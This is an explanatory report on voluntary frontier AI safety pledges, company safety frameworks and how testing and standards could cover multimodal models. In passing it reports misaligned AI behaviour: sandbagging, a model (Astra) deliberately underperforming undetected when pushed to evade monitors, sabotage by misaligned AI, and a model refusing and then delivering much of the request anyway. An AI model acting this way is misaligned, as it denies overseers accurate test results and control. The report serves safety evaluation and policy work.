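# Voluntary frontier AI safety processes and how to extend them into standards for multimodal models

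## The voluntary processes, multimodal models and standards

Frontier AI safety processes are the practices that developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models use to find and reduce the dangers of those models. A developer may test a model for dangerous abilities, screen its training data, guard its weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run or alter the model) and watch how people use it after release. Companies have adopted these practices mostly by choice since 2023, under some pressure from governments. They developed many of the practices on systems that read and wrote text. The leading models now also take in images, audio and video, and some produce them. Each of these kinds of data is called a modality, and a model that handles more than one is multimodal.

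A hypothetical company offers an assistant that handles only text. The company searched the training text for dangerous passages, tested before release whether the assistant could help someone make a biological weapon, and now filters every typed message. Under a planned update, users will be able to send photographs and the assistant will answer aloud. The company has to decide which of its safety practices will still work.

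Some safeguards still work when a company adds images and voice to a text assistant. The controls on the servers that store the weights only need to cover a few new files. The filter needs more work, because it reads only typed words and a user can now photograph a handwritten request. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, gives a subtler example: a picture of lab notes can carry experimental details that the typed question leaves out. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The old tests were run before the assistant could process images, and nobody has searched the new training images. The company must also consider, for the first time, whether listeners can tell that a machine is talking.

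### The nine processes

The British government drew up the nearest thing to a common list of these practices. On 27 October 2023, five days before it opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which sets out nine:

1. Responsible capability scaling: the developer assesses risk before building or releasing a model, decides in advance which levels of risk call for which safeguards, and prepares to pause if the safeguards are not ready.
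2. Model evaluations and red teaming: the developer measures what the model can do with repeatable tests, has people attack it as an adversary would, and lets independent evaluators in, especially before release.
3. Model reporting and information sharing: governments receive the fullest account of a model and its risks, while other developers, users and the public receive narrower versions.
4. Security controls, including securing model weights: the developer protects its models, data and supply chain against hackers, thieves and its own insiders.
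5. Reporting structure for vulnerabilities: outsiders get a clear channel for reporting flaws such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards.
6. Identifiers of AI-generated material: the developer researches watermarks (signals embedded in content that a detector can recognise) and databases of a model's outputs.
7. Prioritising research on risks posed by AI: the developer studies the dangers of its systems, builds defensive tools and shares the results unless sharing would itself cause harm.
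8. Preventing and monitoring model misuse: the developer filters what goes into and comes out of the model, restricts suspicious users and keeps the means to withdraw a model quickly.
9. Data input controls and audits: the developer examines training data for dangerous, private, biased or abusive material and removes some of what it finds.

Six of these, numbers two to seven, restate pledges that leading companies made in July 2023. The government added the last two and put capability scaling first, as the framework that uses the results of the others. On the same day, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published their own safety policies, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

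None of the nine processes was compulsory, alone or in combination. The government called its list a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and warned that some of the practices might turn out to be infeasible or undesirable. Google DeepMind still cites the list as a source in its 2026 safety framework.

The UK government's menu is hard to turn into requirements because it mostly asks developers to "consider", "explore" or "invest in" things. A company that briefly explored watermarks and then dropped the idea would have done what the government suggested. A few passages are more precise. For instance, risk thresholds should rest on observations specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold. That is close to what a standard needs, but the government conceded that the science of evaluation was not mature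 enough to produce a set of observations that would catch every risk.

The government suggested that developers do a fresh risk assessment whenever they make a substantial change that could make a model more dangerous, such as giving it access to tools or plugins. Adding image input fits that description well, although the government did not name it. Most of the other examples are about text, such as a filter that blocks requests for advice on building weapons, or a written instruction telling the model to ignore harmful requests. The government compared media only in the section on identifiers, where text is the difficult case because it is especially hard to watermark and paraphrasing may remove the watermark.

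### The pledges, from Washington to New Delhi

Seven companies signed the White House pledges on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The American National Standards Institute's report on the event, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), highlighted the promise to work with standards bodies. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records.

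There are eight commitments in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. Signatories promise to

- red-team their models, inside and outside the company
- share information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect unreleased weights
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help users recognise AI-generated audio and visual content
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
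- research societal risks
- build systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies meant these promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground.

The fifth commitment requires a signatory to develop watermarks or provenance data (information attached to a file about how it was made) for the audio and images its systems create, along with a tool that lets others check whether a given piece came from them. The mark identifies the service or model and need not identify the user. The commitment exempts content that people can readily recognise as machine-made, and gives the default voices of AI assistants as an example. The company could therefore launch its update to the talking assistant with a stock voice without having to meet these requirements. If it later let users imitate a real person's voice, the exemption would be hard to claim.

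A second limit is that, where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those more powerful overall than the company's current best. This works for larger successors, which the drafters presumably had in mind, but it may exclude an update that adds vision and speech without making the model generally stronger.

At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies made a more structured commitment, under which each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In a safety framework, a developer sets out which severe risks it tracks, how it tests for them and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the signatories, including Samsung and Naver in South Korea, Zhipu in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the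 United Arab Emirates.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in full, commits companies to assess risk across a model's life, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose those thresholds, and say how they will keep models below them. In extreme cases, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also accept that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. The companies were free to choose their own thresholds, and those they use today differ.

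The Seoul commitments changed what companies put in writing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, traces the first published frontier safety policy to September 2023. By the time twenty companies had signed the commitments, METR counted twelve that had published one. The commitments changed little on modalities. Signatories reaffirmed, in nearly the same words, the White House pledge on recognising AI-generated audio and visual content. Both texts mention images and sound only as model outputs, not as user inputs, which is where the company's filter fails.

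On 19 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit, the Indian technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, as IANS reported in *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, alongside Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. They voluntarily pledged to study how people use AI in practice, to inform policy on its economic effects, and to improve how developers evaluate models across languages and cultures.

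Neither pledge concerns thresholds for severe harm. *From Safety to Impact* (Bhatt, 2026) describes this as part of a shift across the whole summit series, from existential risk at Bletchley Park towards adoption and development in New Delhi. The second pledge is still indirectly relevant to multimodal safety. A model trained to refuse harmful requests in English may comply when someone asks in a language its safety training barely covered. The Frontier Model Forum sees the same pattern across modalities, where uneven safety coverage lets an attacker put the reasoning in text and hide a trigger in an image. The Forum advises including images and audio in multilingual evaluations.

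In August 2026 the US government and the large developers agreed on a voluntary arrangement for government review of frontier models, but the government did not publish the terms, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that it calls for internal controls, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress. The phrase "morally binding" is President Trump's, and no one announced a means of enforcement. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees it as a path towards a self-regulation standard, with questions still open. One of them is surely what criteria auditors would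 use. A promise of "robust internal controls" gives an auditor little to measure until somebody specifies the controls, and outsiders who want to specify them cannot draw on the unpublished terms of the August arrangement.

The newest pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, is days old. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse reported on 4 December 2026 that the Ditchley Foundation drafted the ten principles for "responsible development" after King Charles III invited developers and others to Scotland, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies behind them.

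### How a multimodal model works

A text model works on numbers, so software first cuts a sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a long list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. The network passes these vectors through many layers, where each vector picks up information from others. At the end, the network computes which token is likely to come next. To make such a network handle images, engineers attach an encoder, a second network that turns a picture into vectors the main network can use.

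One common encoder cuts the picture into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives (224 ÷ 16)² = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The encoder turns each patch into a vector that also reflects the patches around it, and a small connecting layer converts the vectors to the length the main network uses. The 196 image vectors then join the same sequence as the vectors for the typed question. Engineers train the parts on pictures paired with text until a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" have related effects inside the network.

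Models take in sound in much the same way. Software measures how strong each pitch is in very short slices of the recording, and an encoder turns runs of slices into vectors. Developers often feed in video as a series of still frames, with or without the soundtrack. They rarely use every frame. A model given one frame a second receives 60 of the 1,440 frames in a minute of film shot at 24 frames a second.

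This is why the company's filter fails. It looks for typed words, but the system converts a photographed request directly from pixels to vectors, which the shared network may still interpret correctly.

To produce media, a model needs a decoder, which does the reverse of an encoder's job. In some designs, the shared network predicts tokens that stand for snippets of sound or pieces of an image, and the decoder turns them into a waveform or pixels. In others, the decoder starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the network's internal representation of the user's request. Some systems combine the two methods.

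Multimodal products that look alike can pose quite different risks, depending on whether they generate media or only take it in. Many models accept images or audio but answer only in text. Adding these inputs changes how people can misuse a model, but it does not enable the model to produce fake photographs or cloned voices. Models that generate media can produce such fakes, and they also raise the question of marking their output.

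Other multimodal systems are pipelines, in which separate models pass work along a chain. A voice assistant built this way has one model that transcribes the user's speech, a text model that writes a reply and a third model that reads the reply aloud. The company in the example could add speech output either way. With a pipeline, the reply exists as text before anyone hears it, so the old output filter can still check it. With a single model that generates speech directly, there may be no text unless the company has the model write it or transcribes the audio afterwards. But a pipeline's transcript drops tone of voice and background noise, the transcriber makes mistakes that a test of the text model will never reveal, and the speech model may come from a supplier whose training data the company has not seen.

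Standards writers therefore have to say whether a requirement applies to a model or to the whole system. The UK government wanted outside evaluators to be able to study every component of a deployed system where possible, including filters and plug-ins, since a red team cannot find all the flaws in defences it cannot access. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, so that when a harmful answer gets through, the developer can tell whether the model or its filter failed. The Forum was writing about languages, but the argument applies with little change to images and sound.

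### Frameworks, codes, standards and laws

The documents in this field go by names that sound interchangeable. They differ in who writes them, whom they bind and who checks.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who is bound | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | The developer | That developer, which can also rewrite it | The developer's own staff, and any outsiders it invites |
| Government or summit pledge | Governments and companies together | The signatories, by reputation | Usually nobody with a formal duty; researchers and journalists try |
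| Code of practice | Experts or an industry body, often at a regulator's request | Companies that sign | The body that runs the code, or a regulator if a law gives the code weight |
| Technical standard | Committees of a recognised standards body, such as ISO or the International Telecommunication Union | No one, until a law, contract or customer requires it | The developer, a customer or an independent certifier |
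| Law | A legislature | Every company within its scope | Regulators and courts |

The rows overlap in practice. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows the state to seek penalties if they do not follow it, which gives a company's own document legal force. Developers choose whether to sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, but those who sign can use it to show the European Commission's AI Office how they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

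A rule that developers must test how their models respond to dangerous images would take a different form in a company framework, a code of practice, a standard and a law. In its own framework, a developer might promise to test image inputs before every major release and decide for itself which releases count as major. A code of practice might commit signatories to testing each modality their models accept and reporting the results to a regulator. A standard has to specify the kinds of image used, the number of attempts and the rate of harmful answers that counts as a failure, in enough detail that two laboratories testing the same model would reach the same verdict. Legislators usually leave that detail out, and may require "adequate" testing and let a standard define the term.

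Under European product law, when a company meets a standard that the EU has adopted for the purpose, regulators formally presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. That makes compliance cheaper and more predictable, but it also makes a gap in the standard more serious. If the test method covered only typed prompts, the company's new assistant could pass based on what the old one did.

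## Deciding which models and harms are covered

A developer cannot test for every harm a model might cause, so it first has to choose which harms to look for and which models to examine. Companies record those choices in their safety frameworks. If a developer leaves a harm out, it sets no threshold and runs no test for it, even when images or speech would make that harm much easier to cause.

### From a harm to a threshold

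Developers mostly set their scope in four steps. They name a harm, describe how a model could lead to it, work out what ability the model would need to do so, and attach safeguards to that level of ability. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the third step means finding the "minimal set of capabilities" a model must have to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable paths.

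The biological threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) links a specific harm to a level of model capability and the safeguards that level requires. The harm is a terrorist attack with a known biological agent. A model reaches the level OpenAI calls High if it could give meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to a novice with basic technical training who could not make the weapon alone. Such a model needs strong protections against misuse before release and tighter security during development.

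That threshold concerns what the novice manages to make, so help given over video counts as much as help given in typed answers. A developer can still overlook video when it describes the path the novice would take. If it imagines the novice typing questions, it will probably write only typed questions for its tests and not check whether the model can tell from phone video why a culture failed. OpenAI's biological tests cover laboratory troubleshooting, where video seems likely to help most.

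OpenAI's recent model Astra shows what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Above High, OpenAI has a second level called Critical. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By 1 September it had more evidence, including a chain of exploits Astra had built that ran commands on a computer when a hardened browser opened a file. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms the Critical rating, the company's first, and gives its judgement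 that the new safeguards were sufficient for release.

OpenAI acted in August on doubt alone. A standard could require developers to do the same, so that they cannot treat a missing result as a pass when they have not tested video properly.

### What the companies track

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all revise their frameworks, some of them often. Google DeepMind has published four versions since May 2024. It listed version 3.1, from April 2026, as the latest in July 2026, and in October Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still used the same kinds of level. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was the fifth version that year. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

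OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026 the company added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets California's law and the EU code of practice. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the older framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the older framework, but the posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include no new version.

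| Framework | How severe a harm must be | Harms it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | "Severe", with a lower level for "significant"; no figures | CBRN attacks; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
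| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident | CBRN attacks; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation, without risk tiers |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Catastrophic, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems | Thresholds include chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research |

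Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Google DeepMind builds its framework around critical capability levels, at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Of the two tracked levels so far, one concerns help with CBRN attacks, and the other concerns models with enough stealth and situational awareness that the company could not rule out their undermining human control.

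Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold just below each critical level. Crossing it means that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The company then analyses how close the model is and draws up a response plan. If the critical level still looks distant and the risk acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. Moving it is reasonable if the first estimate was too cautious, but an outside assessor would want to see the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change.

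OpenAI uses five criteria to decide whether to track a harm. The harm must be plausible, severe and new, the ability that could cause it must be measurable, and its effects must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is new if nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. OpenAI also studies, as research categories, some abilities that worry it but don't meet these criteria. One is sandbagging, where a model performs differently in a safety test than in real use.

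If a harm must be measurable to be tracked, a serious harm can go untracked because nobody has yet built a good test for it. This is more likely with speech or video than with text, which evaluators have been testing for longer.

Some of Anthropic's thresholds depend on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. The sabotage threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets, so a company could cross it by giving an unchanged model more responsibility. For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans and recommends more ambitious measures for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It also declines to specify in detail which evaluations will be used to determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and it concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. This approach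 falls well short of the British government's suggestion that several observers with the same information should reach the same answer.

All three companies have a threshold for help with chemical or biological weapons, but they measure that help against different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The companies also consider different users. OpenAI considers a novice with a basic relevant background, while Google DeepMind considers "low to medium resourced actors". The same evidence could therefore place a model above one company's threshold and below another's. A standard would have to specify the user, the task and the baseline before it could set a score.

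### Which models count

A framework addresses a harm only if it covers the model that could cause it. Google DeepMind covers general-purpose models whose abilities come near or exceed those of Google's other models, so the boundary moves as the company's models improve. OpenAI covers every frontier model it plans to release, along with any other release that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold its existing safeguards do not address. A company that knows its own models can apply either definition, but a regulator could not use either one to draw up a list of covered models.

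The European Union uses numbers. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission counts training compute in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic on the numbers in a model. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if it meets two conditions:

- its developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it
- it can generate language, whether as text or audio, or can generate images or video from text.

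The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings heavier duties, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the first threshold. This second threshold has no separate condition on modality.

The Commission treats modality as a rough sign of how general a model is. A model that generates text or speech can do many tasks, whereas a weather-forecasting model does only one, however much compute went into training it. Modality can mislead, so the Commission also considers what the model does. For example, a model that only transcribes speech produces text, but its task is too narrow for it to count as general-purpose.

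The modality condition in the EU test depends only on a model's outputs, so video input does not count, although it may change how someone can misuse the model. Compute is also a poor guide to some media harms, because a small speech model that copies voices well could take fewer than 10²³ operations to train and still be very useful to a fraudster.

### Catastrophes and media harms

The companies disagree about which harms beyond weapons and cyberattacks a framework should cover, including persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had a Critical level for content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the persuasion category because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm and because many of the problems needed solutions across society. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead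 use its terms of service to restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and would watch for violations after release.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but argued that this did not "get OpenAI off the hook". His objection has some merit, since the need for public defences is no reason for a developer to stop measuring what its models can do.

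Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a critical level for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025). The company still labels that level exploratory. In May 2026, OpenAI brought manipulation back in the document it wrote to satisfy regulators. It sets no tiers for manipulation there and argues that monitoring after release often suits this harm better than testing beforehand. The two developers were assessing much the same technology, so the difference probably comes from how each defines a severe harm and how much it trusts the available tests.

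Neither company's category fits generated media well. Google DeepMind's level concerns changes in belief and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model". That fits a voice assistant that persuades someone over several weeks better than it fits a forged video, because the people deceived by the video may never use the model that made it. OpenAI's category includes influence operations and election interference, which could involve forged video, but its definition centres on coordinated campaigns to sway the public. A scam that uses a cloned voice to persuade one employee to transfer money would be hard to place in either category.

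Fake sexual images of real people are even further from the harms the frameworks track. They arguably meet four of OpenAI's five tests for tracking a harm, but they fail on severity. The path to harm is obvious, and evaluators can measure whether a model will make such images. The harm is arguably new in scale, because a skilled editor could fake a photograph in 2021 but could not have produced thousands in an afternoon at almost no cost. Once an image has spread, nobody can reliably recall it. However, even a very large number of victims would not amount to what OpenAI appears to mean by thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

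OpenAI's newer framework sets a threshold of $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If criminals used cloned voices to take $10,000 from each of 100,000 people, the losses would reach $1 billion. Whether they met the threshold would depend on whether the campaign counted as one incident or 100,000.

The companies address these harms in other ways. Google DeepMind leaves them to Google's wider responsibility practices, Anthropic relies on its usage policy for risks short of catastrophe, and OpenAI has other safeguards for less severe harms. The disagreement is about whether these harms should be subject to thresholds, tests before release and recorded decisions, as more severe harms are.

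People who want one standard for both kinds of harm can point to the scrutiny persuasion lost when OpenAI moved it from its tracked harms to its usage rules. For a tracked harm, an internal advisory group reviews test results before release, and the company publishes information about them for major launches. A harm that falls under usage rules may get no such review. One standard would also suit how companies build these products. Adding speech to a model affects its biological risks and its usefulness to fraudsters in the same release, and the same engineers and filters often have to deal with both.

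The case for separate standards is that the four-step method works much less well for media harms. A threshold is useful when most models lack the dangerous ability and a few may be about to gain it. Image models already have the ability to make harmful fakes, since a model good enough to make a convincing portrait can probably make an abusive one. The useful measurements are how often the safeguards fail and whether the person shown agreed. An actor may license her own voice, so the same recording can be legitimate or abusive depending on whether she gave permission, which no capability test can detect.

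A standard for catastrophic risk can reasonably start with frontier models, but a media standard has to include small image and voice generators. Covering both kinds of harm in one process could also draw attention away from the worst outcomes. For example, a biosecurity team that had to approve every new synthetic voice would have less time to assess biological risks. OpenAI says its high bar is meant to give the worst outcomes attention in proportion to their size, and Anthropic keeps its policy focused on catastrophe for a similar reason.

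The arguments for treating catastrophic and media harms separately are stronger for thresholds and test methods than for the decision to reassess, because a new modality is a good reason to revisit both kinds of harm. A sensible arrangement would have one rule for when a developer must reassess, followed by separate requirements for each kind. OpenAI already does something similar for severe risks, with two documents that share biological thresholds almost word for word but use very different figures for severe harm.

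### When a model gains video and speech

Suppose the company with the text assistant goes beyond photographs and lets users show the model live video with sound. The model will answer in speech that it generates directly. Last year, the company assessed the text model and found that it reached none of the thresholds in its framework. The company now has to decide whether that finding still holds.

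The first step is to decide whether this is a new model. Google DeepMind treats versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run, and it requires a full assessment of a new frontier model before its first outside release. If the company had retrained everything from scratch on text, video and sound together, it would have a new model under these rules. Here the engineers attached encoders and a speech decoder to the existing network and trained it further, so the result is a changed version and does not automatically need a full assessment.

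The EU rules need a separate check. Adding video input or speech does not affect the modality condition, because the text model already generated language. However, if the original training took 8 × 10²⁴ operations and the additional training took 3 × 10²⁴, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ puts the model above the threshold for presumed systemic risk. Under another rule of thumb in the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original compute. A different company that bought this model and added the same features would have taken on those duties, because it would have used three-eighths.

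Google DeepMind requires another assessment of a later version of a model if two conditions are met. The version must have meaningful new abilities or materially better performance, and the company must believe that this could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. In deciding this, Google DeepMind reviews the model's modality, along with its provenance, size and scores on general tests. The new assistant meets the first condition because it can now watch someone work and talk to them while they do it, even if its score on every text benchmark is unchanged.

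To apply the second, the company has to go back to the reasons in last year's assessment and check them harm by harm:

- **Biological weapons.** Last year's testers found that novices described their failed experiments too vaguely for the model to correct them. Video removes that obstacle, so the company needs a full new assessment.
- **Cyberattacks.** The model fell short because it could not string exploits together. Seeing a screen is unlikely to change that, and a short set of automated tests should be enough to confirm it.
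- **Manipulation.** The company had only studied typed conversations. A voice can sound warm, urgent or familiar, and the old results give little idea of how people will respond to it, so this needs new work.
- **AI research.** Neither video nor speech gives the model an obvious new advantage, and the company can record why it is keeping the old finding.

Safeguards need to be checked separately from a model's abilities, and OpenAI's rule does this better than Google DeepMind's. OpenAI requires its process for any significant deployment change, including new features, that makes the existing report on abilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applicable. If a model starts giving spoken answers that its old text filter cannot check, a safeguards report based on that filter would be out of date, even if the model had gained no dangerous ability. Google DeepMind's two conditions both depend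 on what the model can do, so a change that weakened only the filter might not meet them, although the company can update its safeguards assessments based on what it learns after release.

The catastrophic risk assessment doesn't cover voice fraud, so the company has to examine it separately. The company planned to offer only stock voices, but a model that takes in a video's soundtrack and generates speech may be able to imitate a person heard in the video, even if no one intended it to. The company should test whether users can get the model to imitate people this way. This update doesn't require it to test for fake sexual images, because the model still doesn't generate images.

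The company therefore needs two full assessments, one short check, new tests of its safeguards and a separate test for voice imitation. Another company using the same frameworks could have decided that its text scores were unchanged and stopped much earlier. A standard could prevent that by requiring reassessment by default whenever a developer adds an input or output modality to a covered model. The developer could keep an earlier finding for a particular harm only if it recorded the reason for the finding and showed, with at least one test in the new modality, that the reason still held. It would also have to retest in that modality every safeguard the earlier decision relied on. An assessor could check all this from the two assessments, the test results and the release date, without judging whether the company's engineers sincerely believed the change was minor.

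## Testing the model in every modality

The company that added live video and speech to its assistant has to decide what each test should measure before writing it. Suppose a tester shows the assistant a photograph of a failed virus culture, asks what went wrong and gets no useful answer. The assistant may have misread the photograph, read it correctly but lacked the knowledge of virology to answer, or known the answer and declined to give it. A score of zero doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and each calls for a different response from the company.

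### Performance, dangerous ability and refusal

| Question | What the tester measures | Version to test |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model perform well? | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | The model as released |
| Does it have a dangerous ability? | Accuracy on tasks an attacker would need to do, or how much further people get with its help | A version without refusals or filters |
| Does it refuse harmful requests? | How often harmful requests get harmful answers, and how often harmless ones get refused | The released model, alone and then with its filters |

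*BioEVAL* (2026) is a benchmark that measures performance in bioengineering. Its pilot set has only ten image questions, which cover gels, growth curves, cell cultures and other laboratory data. A model that got seven right could have a true accuracy between about 35% and 93%, so the set is too small to rank models. A high score would suggest that a model is useful to bioengineers, but it might also slightly concern a biosecurity team, because making a biological weapon also requires reading gels.

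Ability and refusal are harder to separate. In April 2026 SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and compared it with earlier models on a set of questions about dangerous human pathogens. Claude Opus 4 had refused more than 90% of them, so it scores very low if refusals count as wrong answers. It scores higher than GPT-5.5, which answered nearly every question, if refusals are left out, but that score covers only the few questions Opus 4 answered, so neither method fairly measures its knowledge.

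A model may also refuse a request and still help with it. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on protein-design tasks, the model sometimes declined a task and then offered an "alternative" that met much of the original request. A grader that looked only for refusal phrases would have marked those answers as safe.

### The order of testing

The developer starts with the severe harms listed in its safety framework. The UK government suggested also testing for loss of control, bias and weaknesses in the system's security. For each harm, the testers should write down how someone might use each kind of input to cause it. For example, the Frontier Model Forum notes that an attacker could upload a diagram of a target's computer network instead of describing the network in words. When testers set the baseline, the Forum wants them to account for the user's time and expertise as well as the available tools.

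Next, the testers try to draw out everything the model can do, a step known as elicitation. They give it tools and time to reason, repeat each task and, where possible, train it further on similar tasks. SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting and averaged its scores over at least ten runs. With video, testers also need to vary how the system prepares the file. A model that receives one frame a second may miss a laboratory mistake that it would catch at ten frames a second, and an attacker could slow the video down so that the model receives more frames of each action.

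A model may also score low on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors. The setting was artificial, but the result gives developers a reason to compare a surprisingly low score with the model's results on similar harmless tasks.

Testing should begin before training and continue after release. The UK government suggested that developers first test an earlier or comparable model to predict what the new one will do. They would then test the new model at planned points during training, before release, and at regular intervals afterwards. The company in the example could test its model after attaching the video encoder, after adding speech and after training it to refuse. If the model suddenly became better at diagnosing failed experiments, the company would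 know which step caused the change.

At each of these points, the developer needs results with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show what the model can do for someone who steals the weights or gets past its refusals, and tests of the complete product show what ordinary users will encounter. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks without its production filters and notes that this measures only one layer of protection. SecureBio also tested GPT-5.5 with the biological filters off, so it could not draw a clear conclusion about how accurately the released product would refuse.

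After outside evaluators have run their own tests, the developer has to act on all the results. It may change or pause training, add a safeguard, tighten security, restrict access or withdraw a released model. Test results can influence a release only if they arrive beforehand and someone has the authority to delay the release, so the developer should name that person before testing begins. If the developer adds a safeguard, it has to rerun the relevant tests, because a new speech filter, for example, may fail in ways the old one didn't.

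### What outside evaluators need

SecureBio had access to two unfinished versions of GPT-5.5 for one week. It ran automated tests, and three of its specialists spent about 22 hours talking with the models. Even with the filters off, the model still refused requests as it had learned to in training, and it declined so many of the protein-design tasks that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that, for this later model, the evaluators also received a version with neither filters nor learned refusals.

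That is one of several kinds of access the UK government recommended. It also recommended giving evaluators more time for riskier or more complex models, the means to train a model further in a secure setting, and access to families of related models so they can see how an ability grows with size. Evaluators should be free to discuss their findings, except where this would expose trade secrets or help someone cause serious harm.

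*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes three levels of access. The study, for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, drew on 39 experts and had Google's support.

- **Black-box access** lets an evaluator send inputs and see outputs, with only basic documentation.
- **Grey-box access** adds partial information about the model's internal workings, fuller documentation and the ability to train the model further.
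- **White-box access** covers everything, including the weights and the training data.

Black-box access is usually enough to test how often a product refuses. To test for a dangerous ability, evaluators need at least a version of the model without refusals, and they probably need to be able to train it further. White-box access is most useful for finding out why a model behaves as it does. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to give evaluators "sufficient" access, but Hurel and colleagues point out that there is no agreed definition of "sufficient".

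Evaluators of multimodal models also need to be able to submit original image, audio and video files, and to know how the system resizes pictures, selects frames or transcribes speech. Without this information, they can't tell whether the model resisted a harmful request in a video or never received the frames that contained it.

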